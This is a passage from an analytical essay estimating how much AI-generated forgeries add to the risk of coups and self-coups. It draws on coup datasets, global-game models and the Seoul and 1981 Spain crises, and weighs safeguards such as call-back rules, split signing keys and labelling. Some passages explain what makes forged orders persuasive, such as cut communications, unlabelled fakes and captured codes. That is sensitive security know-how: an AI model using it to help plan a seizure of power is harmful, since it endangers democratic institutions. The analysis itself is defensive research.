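Official corrections often took longer than a coup does. In an earlier version of the worked example, the regime fell if about 35 percent of elites had irrevocably chosen a side before the correction. This suggests that, if elites choose at a steady pace, a correction has to arrive within roughly the first third of the struggle to save the regime. In a crisis as short as the one in Seoul, that would be about 56 minutes. Of the corrections in the table, only Zelensky's reply seems likely to have come close to that fast.

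This comparison probably underestimates how fast governments would respond in a power struggle. Nobody in Paris or Abidjan thought the army was about to act on a false report, so officials had less reason to hurry. A government that feared for its survival would respond sooner if it still could. Officers also don't have to wait for an official statement before judging whether a report is real. In Seoul, Lee Jae-myung took less than 17 minutes to realise that the martial-law address was genuine.

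Elites who have a trustworthy way to reach one another can usually check a forgery much faster than governments can issue denials. Losing that contact would matter more than a small improvement in the quality of forgeries. A commander who can call the general supposedly speaking in a recording can check it in a few minutes, however good the fake is. Without a working line, the commander has to judge the recording by ear, which people do only moderately well.

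A fast correction also has to persuade people. During a coup, officers may suspect that a general's denial is forged or coerced. An officer who learns the truth by telephone still has to guess whether the other officers have learned it.

### Evidence that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have tested how serving officers or senior officials respond to forged messages while choosing sides in a simulated coup. Researchers could run one as a war game set in a fictional country, with consenting participants who know that some messages might be false.

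Researchers could randomly vary whether a message was genuine, whether everyone received it and whether the telephones worked. They would need to record what each officer believed about the message, what the officer thought the others believed, how long the officer spent checking and what the officer finally did. Most detection studies measure only what people believe about the message, but an officer who is sure that a recording is fake might still join a coup because they overestimate how many colleagues believed it.

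The experiment could also distinguish between the two models. If officers take messages at face value, telling them that half of all messages are forged should hardly change their behaviour. If they behave like Edmond's citizens, the same warning should make them respond less to every message, including genuine ones. Changing how many people receive a message while keeping its content the same would show how much of its effect comes from publicity.

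A small study could detect only a large effect. If a forgery raised the share of officers who joined from 44 to 82 percent, as in the worked example, about 25 officers in each group would usually be enough to detect the effect. If officers discounted the forgery and the share rose only to 53 percent, it would take nearly 500 in each group. Officers who play together influence one another, so both figures would have to be higher in practice. Few armies would provide a thousand officers, but several could run the same exercise at their staff colleges and pool the results.

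The State Department and similar bodies could publish what they already know about impersonation attempts, including how many there were, how many targets replied, what made people suspicious and how long each discovery took. Communications drills could measure how quickly commanders confirm an unexpected order when their usual channel fails. If nearly all did so within a few minutes, the case that forged announcements could tip a coup would look much weaker. If many acted on the order before confirming it, sceptics would have to explain why officers would be more careful during a real coup.

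## What coup data show about information

An experiment could show how officers respond to a forged message, but not how often information has changed the result of a real coup. Political scientists have compiled lists of coups over decades, and these contain support for both sides of the argument about forgeries. Senior officers succeed much more often than junior ones, which makes sense if a coup depends on convincing others that it has already succeeded. But roughly half of all attempts still succeed, as they did in the age of radio.

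### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 entries from fourteen earlier lists, many of them overlapping, and rejected about 810. Of those, 171 had no evidence that anything had happened, 167 involved no open attempt to take power, and 153 were rebel fighting. One rejected case was the Haitian government's arrest of eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot that might never have gone any further. The finished list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

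The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is much broader. Its current version lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. According to the Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021), a conspiracy is a plot that never gets past planning, and a coup can target a legislature or another top branch of government as well as the executive. The Cline Center (2022) classified the storming of the US Capitol as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea would not count under their rules.

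The datasets also differ in what they record about the people involved. Powell and Thyne mainly record when an attempt happened and whether it succeeded. The Cline Center adds what kind of group started it and what became of the leader. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset because no global list recorded who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the ruling regime. The Cline Center has since added 47 events after examining Colpus, and 66 after reviewing events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

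In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021), Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz compared their own list with five others, including Singh's, one by the political scientist Erica De Bruin and one by the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation. They count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, while Powell and Thyne require seven. The table shows their comparison and adds the Cline Center's current figures.

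| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Powell and Thyne** | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| **Albrecht and colleagues** | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| **De Bruin** | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| **Center for Systemic Peace** | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| **Singh** | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| **Cline Center, older version (military coups)** | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
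| **Cline Center, current version without conspiracies** | 1945–2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

Even among the four lists that cover 1950 to 2017, the success rate ranges from 40 to 51 percent. That 11-point gap is as large as the increase in a coup's chance of success from a fully believed forgery in the worked example. A researcher could find or miss an effect of that size just by changing the definition of a coup.

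There are also too few coups to show directly whether forgeries matter. A researcher would usually need about 320 attempts with a forgery and 320 without to detect a rise in the success rate from 50 to 61 percent. Albrecht and colleagues count 54 attempts between 2000 and 2017, or three a year. At that rate, it would take more than a century to collect 320 attempts with forgeries, even if every attempt had one that everybody believed. Coups have become more common since then. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov 2026) counts eleven in Africa alone between 2020 and 2025. But a large enough sample would still take decades to collect, so lists of coups can only help to test the theory that forgeries should matter.

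### Why generals succeed more often

Singh divides coup attempts by the rank of their leaders. Attempts from the top usually involve generals. Those from the middle involve majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, and those from the bottom involve captains, junior officers and enlisted soldiers. Of the 471 attempts in Singh's data, 197 came from the middle or bottom. According to Orbach's summary of the results, the chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleaders.

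Albrecht and colleagues similarly separate "elite officers", who already belong to the political leadership, from "combat officers", who do not. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of 191 attempts, and combat officers in 29 percent of 286. The groups don't correspond exactly to rank. Colonel Nasser counts as a combat officer in Egypt's 1952 coup, even though a general took part, but as an elite officer in 1954, when he belonged to the junta.

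This pattern fits the coordination account well. A general can summon the other commanders to a meeting, give orders through the usual channels and make a takeover look settled before anyone has to fight. Singh calls these advantages "soft power". A captain has none of them and may have to seize a radio station to reach the same people.

The pattern also counts against the idea that popular support decides whether coups succeed. Albrecht and colleagues argue that combat officers are more likely to share the grievances of society at large, yet most coup attempts by combat officers fail.

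It is much weaker evidence against the idea that coups are battles, because generals can order thousands of soldiers to move, sometimes without telling them why, and often know how the government plans to respond to a coup. They may also be better at recognising when a government is weak.

The global game gives a rough limit on how much of the gap expectations could explain. Expectations can decide the outcome only for regimes whose strength is between 0 and 1. If strengths follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, as Baker and colleagues assume, at most 38 percent of regimes lie in that range. So even if every elite joined a coup led by an elite officer and nobody joined one led by a combat officer, the success rates would differ by at most 38 points. The actual difference is 47 points, so under this assumption at least some of it must come from something besides expectations, such as control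 of troops or a better choice of target. The limit would be higher if regimes varied less in strength than the model assumes.

The outcome can also affect who seems to have led a coup. In Tokyo in February 1936, Orbach writes, the junior officers had senior allies who withdrew their support once the revolt stalled. If the revolt had succeeded, one of those allies might have ended up in charge, and later researchers might have recorded it as a coup led by senior officers. Such mistakes would make senior officers look more successful at leading coups than they were.

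If junior officers' coups fail because they cannot make success look certain, a forged endorsement from a general could partly solve that problem. It would help much less if they fail because they have too few troops. Success rates by rank cannot show which explanation is right, because a real general brings both troops and credibility.

### Estimating how much elites know

Baker and colleagues fit a global game directly to the Cline Center's coup records. Their data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They count several attempts in the same country and year as one, which leaves 839 country-years with a coup attempt. A coup succeeded in 376 of these.

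In their model, a coup attempt begins whenever the expected benefit of a successful coup is positive. The elites then play the game described earlier. The researchers let income, economic growth, democracy and other characteristics affect the benefit of a coup, the strength of the regime or both.

Data on whether coups succeeded are not enough on their own to estimate σ, the noise in elites' private readings, but data on how many people joined can help. If readings are almost perfect, nearly everyone joins a coup against a regime that will fall, and almost no one joins one against a regime that will survive. Noisier readings produce more attempts that only some people join.

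Baker and colleagues call an attack weak if at most 10 percent of potential participants join, and strong if at least 90 percent do. Suppose the critical strength is 0.5 and regime strengths are also centred on 0.5. If σ is 0.1, an attack is strong against any regime weaker than 0.37 and weak against any regime stronger than 0.63. About 10 percent of attacks fall between these limits. If σ is 1, the limits are −0.78 and 1.78, and 80 percent of attacks fall between them.

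The researchers also learn about σ from coordination errors, meaning weak attacks that succeed and strong attacks that fail. Neither should happen if everyone knows the regime's strength.

| Attack | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| **Neither weak nor strong** | 254 | 305 | 55% |
| **Strong** | 11 | 71 | 87% |
| **All** | 463 | 376 | 45% |

The estimate of σ is 1.02 without country characteristics and typically about 1.75 with them. Both are below 2.51, the limit beyond which the model may have several stable outcomes. In the researchers' preferred version, σ more than doubles between 1950 and 2021, which would mean that elites were judging their regimes less and less accurately long before deepfakes. But this trend is no longer statistically significant if attacks with up to 20 percent participation count as weak and those with at least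 80 percent count as strong.

### Problems with measuring the size of an attack

Much of the very strong link the table seems to show between participation and a coup's result probably comes from the labels. No coup dataset records what share of the elite joined, so Baker and colleagues treat "conspiratorial" coups as weak and "popular" ones as strong.

In the version of the Cline Center's data that Baker and colleagues used, "conspiracy" means a plot thwarted before the plotters could carry it out. This seems very likely to be the label behind the 198 weak attacks. In one passage, Baker and colleagues attribute the labels to Powell and Thyne's dataset, but that dataset excludes plots. If the 198 cases are conspiracies in the Cline Center's sense, they all failed by definition, so they can't show what happens when plotters act and few people join them.

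The label for strong attacks has a similar problem. It refers to popular revolts, in which most participants may be protesters rather than commanders, and a huge protest does not show that 90 percent of officers have changed sides. The Cline Center's definition of a popular revolt also describes leaders falling or resigning under pressure from mass unrest, so the category is biased towards successes.

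Without the 198 weak cases, 59 percent of the remaining coup-years had a successful coup. The useful comparison is then between popular coups, which had an 87 percent success rate, and unclassified ones, which had a 55 percent rate. The difference is still large, but popular coups may succeed more often because they target governments that are already collapsing.

The model also fits the weak cases badly. The estimates without country characteristics imply that about 8 percent of coup-years, or around 70 of the 839, should have had a weak attack that succeeded, but none did. They also imply a success rate of nearly 60 percent, while the actual rate was 45 percent. Treating a plot that the police stopped as an attack that few people joined probably distorts the estimate of σ, although the direction is unclear.

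### What more reliable information would have changed

Baker and colleagues use their model to estimate how history might have differed. They generate 200 sets of hidden values, such as regime strengths, that are consistent with what happened. They then change one country characteristic by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, and calculate the new outcomes. Missing data on these characteristics reduce the sample to 398 coup-years, 173 of them successful.

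| Change of one standard deviation | Coup-years | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More democracy** | −7.1% | −7.8% | −6.0% |
| **More coup-proofing** | No change | −11.9% | +15.5% |
| **More reliable information** | No change | −0.18% | +0.24% |

Coup-proofing measures are meant to protect a government from its own army. In these data they seem to make coups more successful, but Baker and colleagues suggest that governments adopt them because they are already vulnerable.

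More reliable information hardly changes who wins. Successful coup-years rise from 173 to an average of 173.4, well within the variation between simulations. But the coordination error rate falls from 0.75 to 0.35 percent. On this evidence, better information mostly protects people from joining coups that will fail.

The first result, that the quality of information barely affects who wins, comes from simulating a very small improvement in information. With the reported coefficient, one standard deviation on the reliability index reduces σ by only about 8 percent. In the earlier example of a regime that elites think is strong (*z* = 1), reducing σ by that much from 1 would raise a coup's chance of success only from 21.7 to 22.5 percent. Sceptics can reasonably cite the result as a reason to doubt that a few forgeries would do much, but we should expect a result close to zero even if large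 changes in information matter a great deal.

The average can also hide opposing effects, since the effect of noise depends on a regime's reputation. These effects could largely cancel out across 398 coup-years, even if information decided some individual cases.

The result on coordination errors rests on three strong attacks that failed, which account for the 0.75 percent. The simulations reduce these to an average of 1.2 and add an average of 0.2 weak attacks that succeed. If researchers had classified just one of the three differently, the original rate would have been 0.5 percent. With so few cases, the data are compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.2 to 2.2 percent.

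This measure also misses most of the errors a forgery might cause. Baker and colleagues would not count the failed coup that followed the discounted forgery in the worked example, because only 53 percent of elites joined it, well short of 90 percent.

The link between the index and σ is also weak. It is significant only at the 10 percent level in the preferred version, and is not significant even at that level in any of the four alternatives that allow more characteristics to affect the outcome or add controls for region or decade. With the wider 20 and 80 percent thresholds, the estimated effect shrinks by about three quarters.

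### Why the simulation says little about forgeries

The reliability index is meant to describe how precise people's information about the regime is, and the model uses the previous year's value. It does not measure forgery, so a country could score well and still face a convincing forgery during a coup. The data also end in 2021, before today's voice and video generators existed.

In the estimated model, elites' shared belief about regimes is correct on average, and σ measures only the noise in their private readings. A forgery that elites believe makes the shared belief itself wrong, and the researchers did not simulate this case.

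More reliable information also cannot affect the number of attempts, because in this model it matters only after an attempt has begun. The "no change" in the table is therefore an assumption, and it conflicts with Capozza's account, in which plotters wait until their odds are good enough.

Baker and colleagues did not simulate less reliable information, which AI seems more likely to bring. Reversing the sign of their result would not be a safe way to estimate its effect, because the effects of adding and removing noise are not equal and opposite. If σ is typically 1.75, a 45 percent increase would take it past the limit of 2.51, so a severe loss of trust could make coups harder to predict as well as changing how often they succeed.

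The researchers present the simulations as illustrations rather than firm conclusions. Their main contribution is to show that this kind of model can be estimated from coup data. The results slightly support the view that information affects who gets hurt more than it affects who wins, but they are very weak evidence about deepfakes.

### The records that would settle more

Coup datasets usually give each event a date, but the advantage in a power struggle can shift several times in a day. For example, a dataset that lists South Korea's 2024 self-coup as a single failed attempt cannot show whether the minutes before the National Assembly's gates closed affected the outcome.

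A more useful dataset would follow each crisis hour by hour, or minute by minute where possible. For every important message, it would record when it appeared, who seemed to have sent it, whether it was genuine and which elites received it. It would also record each denial and whether the telephones were working. For each commander, minister or security chief, it would record when they joined the coup, refused to join or openly backed the government, and where the nearest hostile troops were.

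The order of events could then help distinguish between the competing explanations. If distant commanders changed sides soon after a broadcast, before any troops reached them, that would support the coordination account. If they changed sides only when tanks arrived, that would support the view of coups as battles. Sceptics would expect commanders to telephone before moving. People more worried about doubt would expect long delays after genuine messages, especially messages that someone had called fake.

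Hourly records would also yield more data from each coup. Thirty coups with twenty commanders each would provide 600 decisions instead of 30 outcomes. Commanders in the same coup influence one another, so if the correlation between their choices were 0.2, the 600 decisions would contain about as much information as 125 independent ones. That could be enough to detect an effect as large as the believed forgery's in the worked example, but not one as small as the discounted forgery's.

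The dataset would need to include false alarms, such as the rumours about Côte d'Ivoire and France, as well as plots that nobody launched. Orbach describes how the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of mid-ranking Japanese officers, twice abandoned a coup when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed ready to resist. Expectations may have decided the outcome both times, but a list of open attempts would include neither plot.

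Leaving out plots that never go ahead could reverse the apparent effect of forgeries. Suppose that of 50 plots without a forgery, 10 go ahead and 5 succeed, while of 50 plots with one, 20 go ahead and 8 succeed. Forgeries would have increased the number of successful coups from 5 to 8, but a list of attempts would show a lower success rate with forgeries (40 percent) than without them (50 percent).

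Researchers could build on existing data. The Cline Center publishes a 365-page document listing its sources for each event, and its 281 conspiracies could provide cases of plots that never went ahead. Powell and Thyne's 167 rejected cases with no open attempt could provide more. Some of these plots will have been invented, so the dataset should record the strength of the evidence for each. It could leave out the content of forgeries and how people made them, because the analysis needs only their timing, apparent source and reach.

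The hardest part would be finding out when people made up their minds. Officers who waited to see who was winning have good reason to say later that they were loyal from the start. Broadcast recordings, phone logs and timestamped messages are more reliable than memories, but they may be easier to obtain after a failed coup, when courts investigate the plotters, than after a successful one, when the plotters control the archives.

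## How much this adds to the risk of illegitimate seizures, and what could reduce it

Nobody has hour-by-hour records of what commanders heard and when they chose a side, so any estimate of how much AI adds to the risk of a coup has to combine known base rates with guesses. It helps to separate three effects, because they call for different safeguards.

Plotters might launch attempts they would otherwise have put off or dropped. An attempt might also become more likely to succeed once begun. And people who would defend the constitution might take longer to act, because they doubt a genuine warning or can't tell whether their colleagues believe it. This delay also makes success more likely, but it can happen without a forgery, and it matters most when the person breaking the law is already in office.

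### A rough calculation

If a country has an 8 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and an attempt has a 45 percent chance of succeeding, the yearly risk of a successful coup is 0.08 × 0.45, or 3.6 percent. The 8 and 45 percent figures are close to the averages in the Cline Center records to which Baker and colleagues fitted their model.

All the other inputs are invented. Suppose that one attempt in five meets a forgery that favours the plotters, that elites believe one such forgery in four before anyone corrects it, and that belief raises the chance of success to 60 percent. The added yearly risk is

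0.08 × 0.20 × 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.0006,

or 0.06 percentage points. If every attempt met a believed forgery, the added risk would be 0.08 × 0.15, or 1.2 points.

Over ten years, the chance of at least one successful coup is about 31 percent without forgeries. With the low estimate of their effect, it is still about 31 percent, and with the high estimate it rises to about 39 percent. Across fifty such countries, the low estimate means one extra successful coup roughly every 33 years, and the high estimate means three every five years.

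The high estimate is twenty times the low one only because they use different guesses about how often forgeries appear during attempts and how often elites believe them in time. No dataset measures either rate. The low estimate seems more realistic for now, since no unit is known to have acted on the forged appeals in Ukraine and India. The 15 points that a believed forgery adds is also a guess, though it lies between the 11 points it added in the worked example and the 20 it added once the regime's supporters were also guessing.

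The records seem to include thwarted plots among the failed attempts. Excluding those plots would not change the 3.6 percent, but it would reduce the number of attempts a forgery could affect by about a quarter.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is a possible increase in attempts. If the yearly chance of an attempt rose from 8 percent to 8.13 percent, that would add as much risk as all the forgeries in the low estimate. A rise to 9 percent would add 0.45 percentage points, more than seven times as much.

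There is some reason to expect plotters to respond to better odds. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and self-coups, statistically models the decision to attempt a coup together with its outcome, and finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether people attempt one. This fits Capozza's account of plotters who wait for the right moment. But plotters would have to think that forgeries improve their odds, and so far they have little reason to. A general loss of trust could even deter them, since they also need to know whom they can rely on.

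The calculation also counts only forgeries that help plotters. A false report that the rebels have surrendered could save a government, and if such reports were as common and persuasive as the plotters' forgeries, the two effects on the success rate would roughly cancel out. Forgeries would still do harm, because officers misled by either side would be making fatal mistakes.

Nor does the calculation include genuine messages that people dismiss as fake, which may matter more than forgeries in a self-coup.

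### Coup-prone states and established democracies

A country's political history changes its risk far more than forgeries are likely to. *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) estimates that the yearly risk of a coup ending a democracy falls from 1 in 33 when the democracy is new to 1 in 200 after about two decades. The table applies the same invented inputs to these estimates.

| | Yearly risk of a successful coup | Added by forgeries, low estimate | Added by forgeries, high estimate |
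|---|---|---|---|
| **Country in the calculation** | 3.6% | 0.06 points | 1.2 points |
| **New democracy** | 3.0% | 0.05 points | 1.0 point |
| **Democracy older than about 20 years** | 0.5% | 0.008 points | 0.17 points |

For an older democracy, the low estimate is one extra coup every 12,000 years. Even that is probably too high, because officers in a calm country have little reason to believe a coup is under way.

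In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), the journal article behind his estimates, Svolik finds that democracies can reach a point at which the risk of a military coup drops and stays low. He finds no such point for takeovers by incumbents, which account for 27 of the 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Many of these takeovers were slow, and a forged announcement would have mattered little in them because courts and journalists would have had months to check it. In a sudden self-coup, courts and journalists would have much less time.

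### Why self-coups are different

In an article republished by Asia Times after the events in Seoul, John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who helped build the Colpus dataset, count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

A success rate that high leaves little room for an increase. In the calculation above, a believed forgery multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The same change would raise a self-coup's chance of success from 80 to 88 percent, turning two in every five failures into successes. Because at most nine of the 46 attempts failed, researchers could not detect such a change in the data.

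Chin and Wright find that most failures of such seizures happen when military and party elites defect, so anything that delays those defections helps the leader. In Seoul, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and the motion needed 151 votes. If 40 of those lawmakers, about one in five, had stayed home because they thought President Yoon's address was fake, the motion would have failed.

With television, telephones and group chats all working, so many lawmakers were unlikely to stay in doubt. Even Lee Jae-myung's doubt was brief. A leader who cut communications first would be harder for the defenders to counter.

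Doubt of this kind may be a bigger problem in established democracies than in coup-prone states. Lee doubted the address because martial law seemed unthinkable, but people who have lived through several coups would probably have believed it at once. Established democracies face fewer coup attempts, but their elites may be slower to recognise a real one.

### Orders that officers can authenticate

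In an authenticated command channel, each order carries a code that only an authorised sender can produce, so the officer who receives it can check the code instead of judging the voice. This should work well against outsiders, because cloning a general's voice doesn't give them the general's code. However, there seems to be no published test of how such channels perform during a coup, and they offer no protection if officers are used to taking urgent orders over ordinary messaging apps. Plotters who capture a headquarters may also capture its codes, which would make their false orders more convincing.

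The more serious problem with authentication is that the people at the top control the channel that carries orders. President Yoon's orders on 3 December 2024 were authentic. Perfect authentication would have let every soldier sent to the National Assembly confirm this, but they would still have had to decide whether the orders were lawful. Authentication might even make refusal harder, because an officer who wants to wait can no longer claim to be unsure who gave the order.

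The harm could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has a 1 percent chance of a self-coup each year and that an authenticated channel makes a self-coup 6 percentage points more likely to succeed. That adds 0.06 percentage points to the yearly risk, which cancels the low estimate of the benefit from stopping every forgery.

One remedy is to require that someone the leader cannot dismiss also approve the most dangerous orders, such as sending troops into a legislature. Forethought similarly recommends that, if military AI could replace soldiers, no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. But it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power.

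Spain's 1981 coup attempt shows how a second source of authority can both help and confuse. Powell (2019), in *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain*, explains that the 1978 constitution gave the king "supreme command of the armed forces" but put the government in charge of military administration and defence. The constitution didn't make clear how these powers fitted together. When Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 armed Civil Guards stormed the Congress of Deputies on 23 February 1981, they took the ministers hostage, but the king was elsewhere and soldiers still recognised his authority. According to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), Tejero and the generals Alfonso Armada and Jaime Milans del Bosch all claimed to speak for the king.

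### Calling back

Under a call-back rule, an officer who receives an unexpected order hangs up and calls the supposed sender on a number already on file. This works against a cloned voice and against someone who falsely claims to speak for a superior, as the Spanish plotters did. If it cut the share of forgeries that officers believe in time to matter from one in four to one in twenty, the low estimate would fall from 0.06 points to 0.012.

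Making the call compulsory has another advantage: if everyone has to call, an officer no longer looks disloyal for asking.

Spain's 1981 coup attempt also provides some evidence that direct contact can restrain commanders, although there the king made the calls. King Juan Carlos wrote in his recent memoirs that he spent hours on the telephone with all eleven captains general, who commanded Spain's military regions. By his account, half of them favoured the coup but would not go against him. In the 153 documents about the coup that Spain declassified in February 2026, the newspaper Ara found references to some calls from the palace but no transcript of these conversations, so the story depends on the king's own account, which flatters him.

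The timing makes it plausible that the calls mattered. Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono (2026), in *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*, report that the king heard about the assault on the radio at 6:22 p.m. and went on television shortly after 1 a.m. For more than six and a half hours, commanders had to decide what to do without having seen him condemn the coup. Singh credits the broadcast with defeating the coup, which collapsed some hours later, but the calls may already have done much to defeat it. We cannot separate the two effects.

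A general today could not rely on a call that seemed to come from the king, and would have to ring the palace back. That requires a working line, which gives power to whoever runs the telephone network. A call-back rule that depends on the defence ministry's exchange is of little use if the defence minister is one of the plotters, so officers need more than one way to reach each other. They also need someone outside the chain of command whom they can ask whether an order is lawful, because calling back a president who is attempting a self-coup would confirm only that the order is genuine.

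### Signed statements and a second way onto the air

In June 2026 Nigeria's Defence Headquarters disowned a viral video that falsely portrayed the Chief of Defence Staff and that some people attributed to the Chief of Army Staff. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) quotes the headquarters' spokesman, Major General Samaila Uba, as saying that the video did not represent any official communication involving either man. The report does not mention AI, but whatever tools the makers used, viewers had to wait for a denial and then decide whether to trust the people who issued it.

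If the headquarters cryptographically signed all its recordings, viewers could check for a signature themselves. These signatures, often called content credentials, also show whether anyone has altered a file since it was signed. But they help only if the right people hold the signing key. A president who escapes the palace without the key can release only unsigned videos, and a leader attempting a self-coup would have the key and could sign anything.

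Dividing control of the key would help with both problems. Suppose five office-holders, including the speaker of the legislature and the chief justice, each hold part of it, and any three can sign together. If each has a 20 percent chance of coming under the plotters' control, the plotters have about a 6 percent chance of getting enough parts to sign, compared with 20 percent if one person holds the whole key. The defenders also have about a 6 percent chance of being left with too few parts.

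Those figures assume that the plotters catch each person independently, but in practice they would try to arrest everyone at once. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* reports that the leaders of both major parties, including Yoon's own, were to be arrested that night.

A signed statement also has to reach people. A backup studio or transmitter stops plotters from silencing a government by taking one building. President Erdoğan's appearance on CNN Türk during the 2016 coup attempt suggests that staying on air can help a government survive, but a few cases like it are weak evidence, because a government that still has loyal broadcasters often has loyal troops too.

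If only the president can use the backup studio, it offers no protection against a self-coup. The martial-law decree in Seoul placed all media under military control, according to *What Just Happened in South Korea?* (Draudt-Véjares, 2024). Lee could still livestream his journey to the Assembly because nobody had enforced the decree against him. A legislature with its own transmitter, or a standing arrangement with several broadcasters, would depend less on such a decree going unenforced.

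### What the EU's labelling rules can do

Governments can also require labels on synthetic media. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* state that companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output. Those who use it must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and the EU's AI Office enforces them for the systems it supervises.

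Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, so the deadline has only just passed. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarises the details. Around 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. It generally requires two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the Commission has not found one technique that is good enough alone. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that someone checking a file does not have to try each company's tool. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever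 is higher.

These rules will probably do more to limit careless fakes than deliberate ones. The teenager who invented a coup in France wanted customers for his courses. If his software had added a mark to the video, platforms might have labeled it automatically. The code also gives journalists and fact-checkers free access to detectors, which could speed up corrections.

A labelling fine is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit treason, who can use software that adds no marks or try to remove them. The code makes it optional for providers to offer forensic detection of files whose marks have been removed, because the available tools do not yet meet the Act's standards. The rules also do not affect real footage with a false caption, which made up most of the supposed evidence of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire.

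Labels could even make an unlabeled forgery more convincing. Suppose one recording in ten is fake and 90 percent of the fakes are labeled. Only about 1 percent of unlabeled recordings are then fake, and people will learn to trust them. During a coup, forgers have every reason to avoid labels. If none of the fakes were labeled, 10 percent of unlabeled recordings would be fake, and an officer who relied on everyday experience would underestimate the danger by a factor of about nine.

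Governments enforce the labelling rules, which exempt systems that the law allows them to use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The exemption has ordinary uses, but a leader who calls the opposition criminals might try to stretch it.

### Platforms

Removing a forgery from social media limits how many people see it, but platforms have been slow. *France's Macron Upset With Facebook* (Abo Marq, 2025) recounts that Facebook refused to take down a video falsely reporting a coup in France. Three days after Macron first learned of the video, it was still online, with a small label warning of possible digital alteration. Most coups are over in less than three days. A company would presumably act faster if soldiers were in the streets, but it would also find it harder to establish what was true.

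An emergency hotline between governments and platforms could reduce the delay to minutes. But it would be just as useful to a president who wanted to suppress a genuine video of soldiers breaking into parliament by calling it a deepfake. Platforms could reduce this danger by labelling disputed videos or slowing their spread instead of deleting them, and by accepting reports from legislatures, courts and independent fact-checkers as well as ministers. A wrong label is easier to correct than a deletion, but in a short crisis it might still cause harm before anyone corrected it.

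### Legislatures that know when and where to meet

A legislature can prepare for a self-coup by agreeing in advance that members will gather whenever anyone appears to declare an emergency, and by naming a second meeting place in case troops block the first. Members would then not have to decide whether a video was genuine before setting out, and they would have a better idea of what their colleagues would do.

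This is easier to justify than moving troops on an unconfirmed report, because a false alarm wastes only an evening of lawmakers' time. In the terms of the two-officer game, if the loss from a wasted journey is a tenth of the gain from stopping a real self-coup, a lawmaker should go if the chance of helping to stop one is above about 9 percent. The loss is much greater if the declaration is real and too few others turn up, since those who do may face arrest. The rule therefore works best if lawmakers can arrive before the police.

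Lawmakers in Seoul had no such head start, and the speaker, Woo Won-shik, had to climb a wall to get into the National Assembly. An online session would have avoided the blocked gates, but it would have depended on a network the president might cut, and someone would have had to verify that each face on the screen belonged to a real lawmaker.

The Assembly can demand that a president lift martial law but cannot veto the declaration, according to OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025). Draudt-Véjares notes that the law sets no deadline for the president to comply. Yoon took about three hours, and during that time soldiers had orders he had not yet withdrawn, even though the Assembly had voted to end martial law.

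Control of the legislature also matters. Chin and Wright report that 18 of the 190 votes came from Yoon's own party, so the other 172 would have been enough. A leader whose party holds a majority has less to fear from a rule that helps lawmakers meet, because many of its members would have to defect for a vote against the leader to pass.

A vote also works only if soldiers respect it. OPB reports that the South Korean military balked at using force, and the political scientist Kang Won-taek attributes this partly to the events of May 1980, when the army killed protesters in Gwangju. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only the military's restraint stopped Yoon. The lawmakers probably deserve some credit too, because their vote gave officers a public and lawful reason to disobey an order they knew was genuine. But officers have to be willing to act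 on that reason. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, argues that Yoon had politicised the security sector before the crisis, and that such partisan networks can undermine even well-established democracies.
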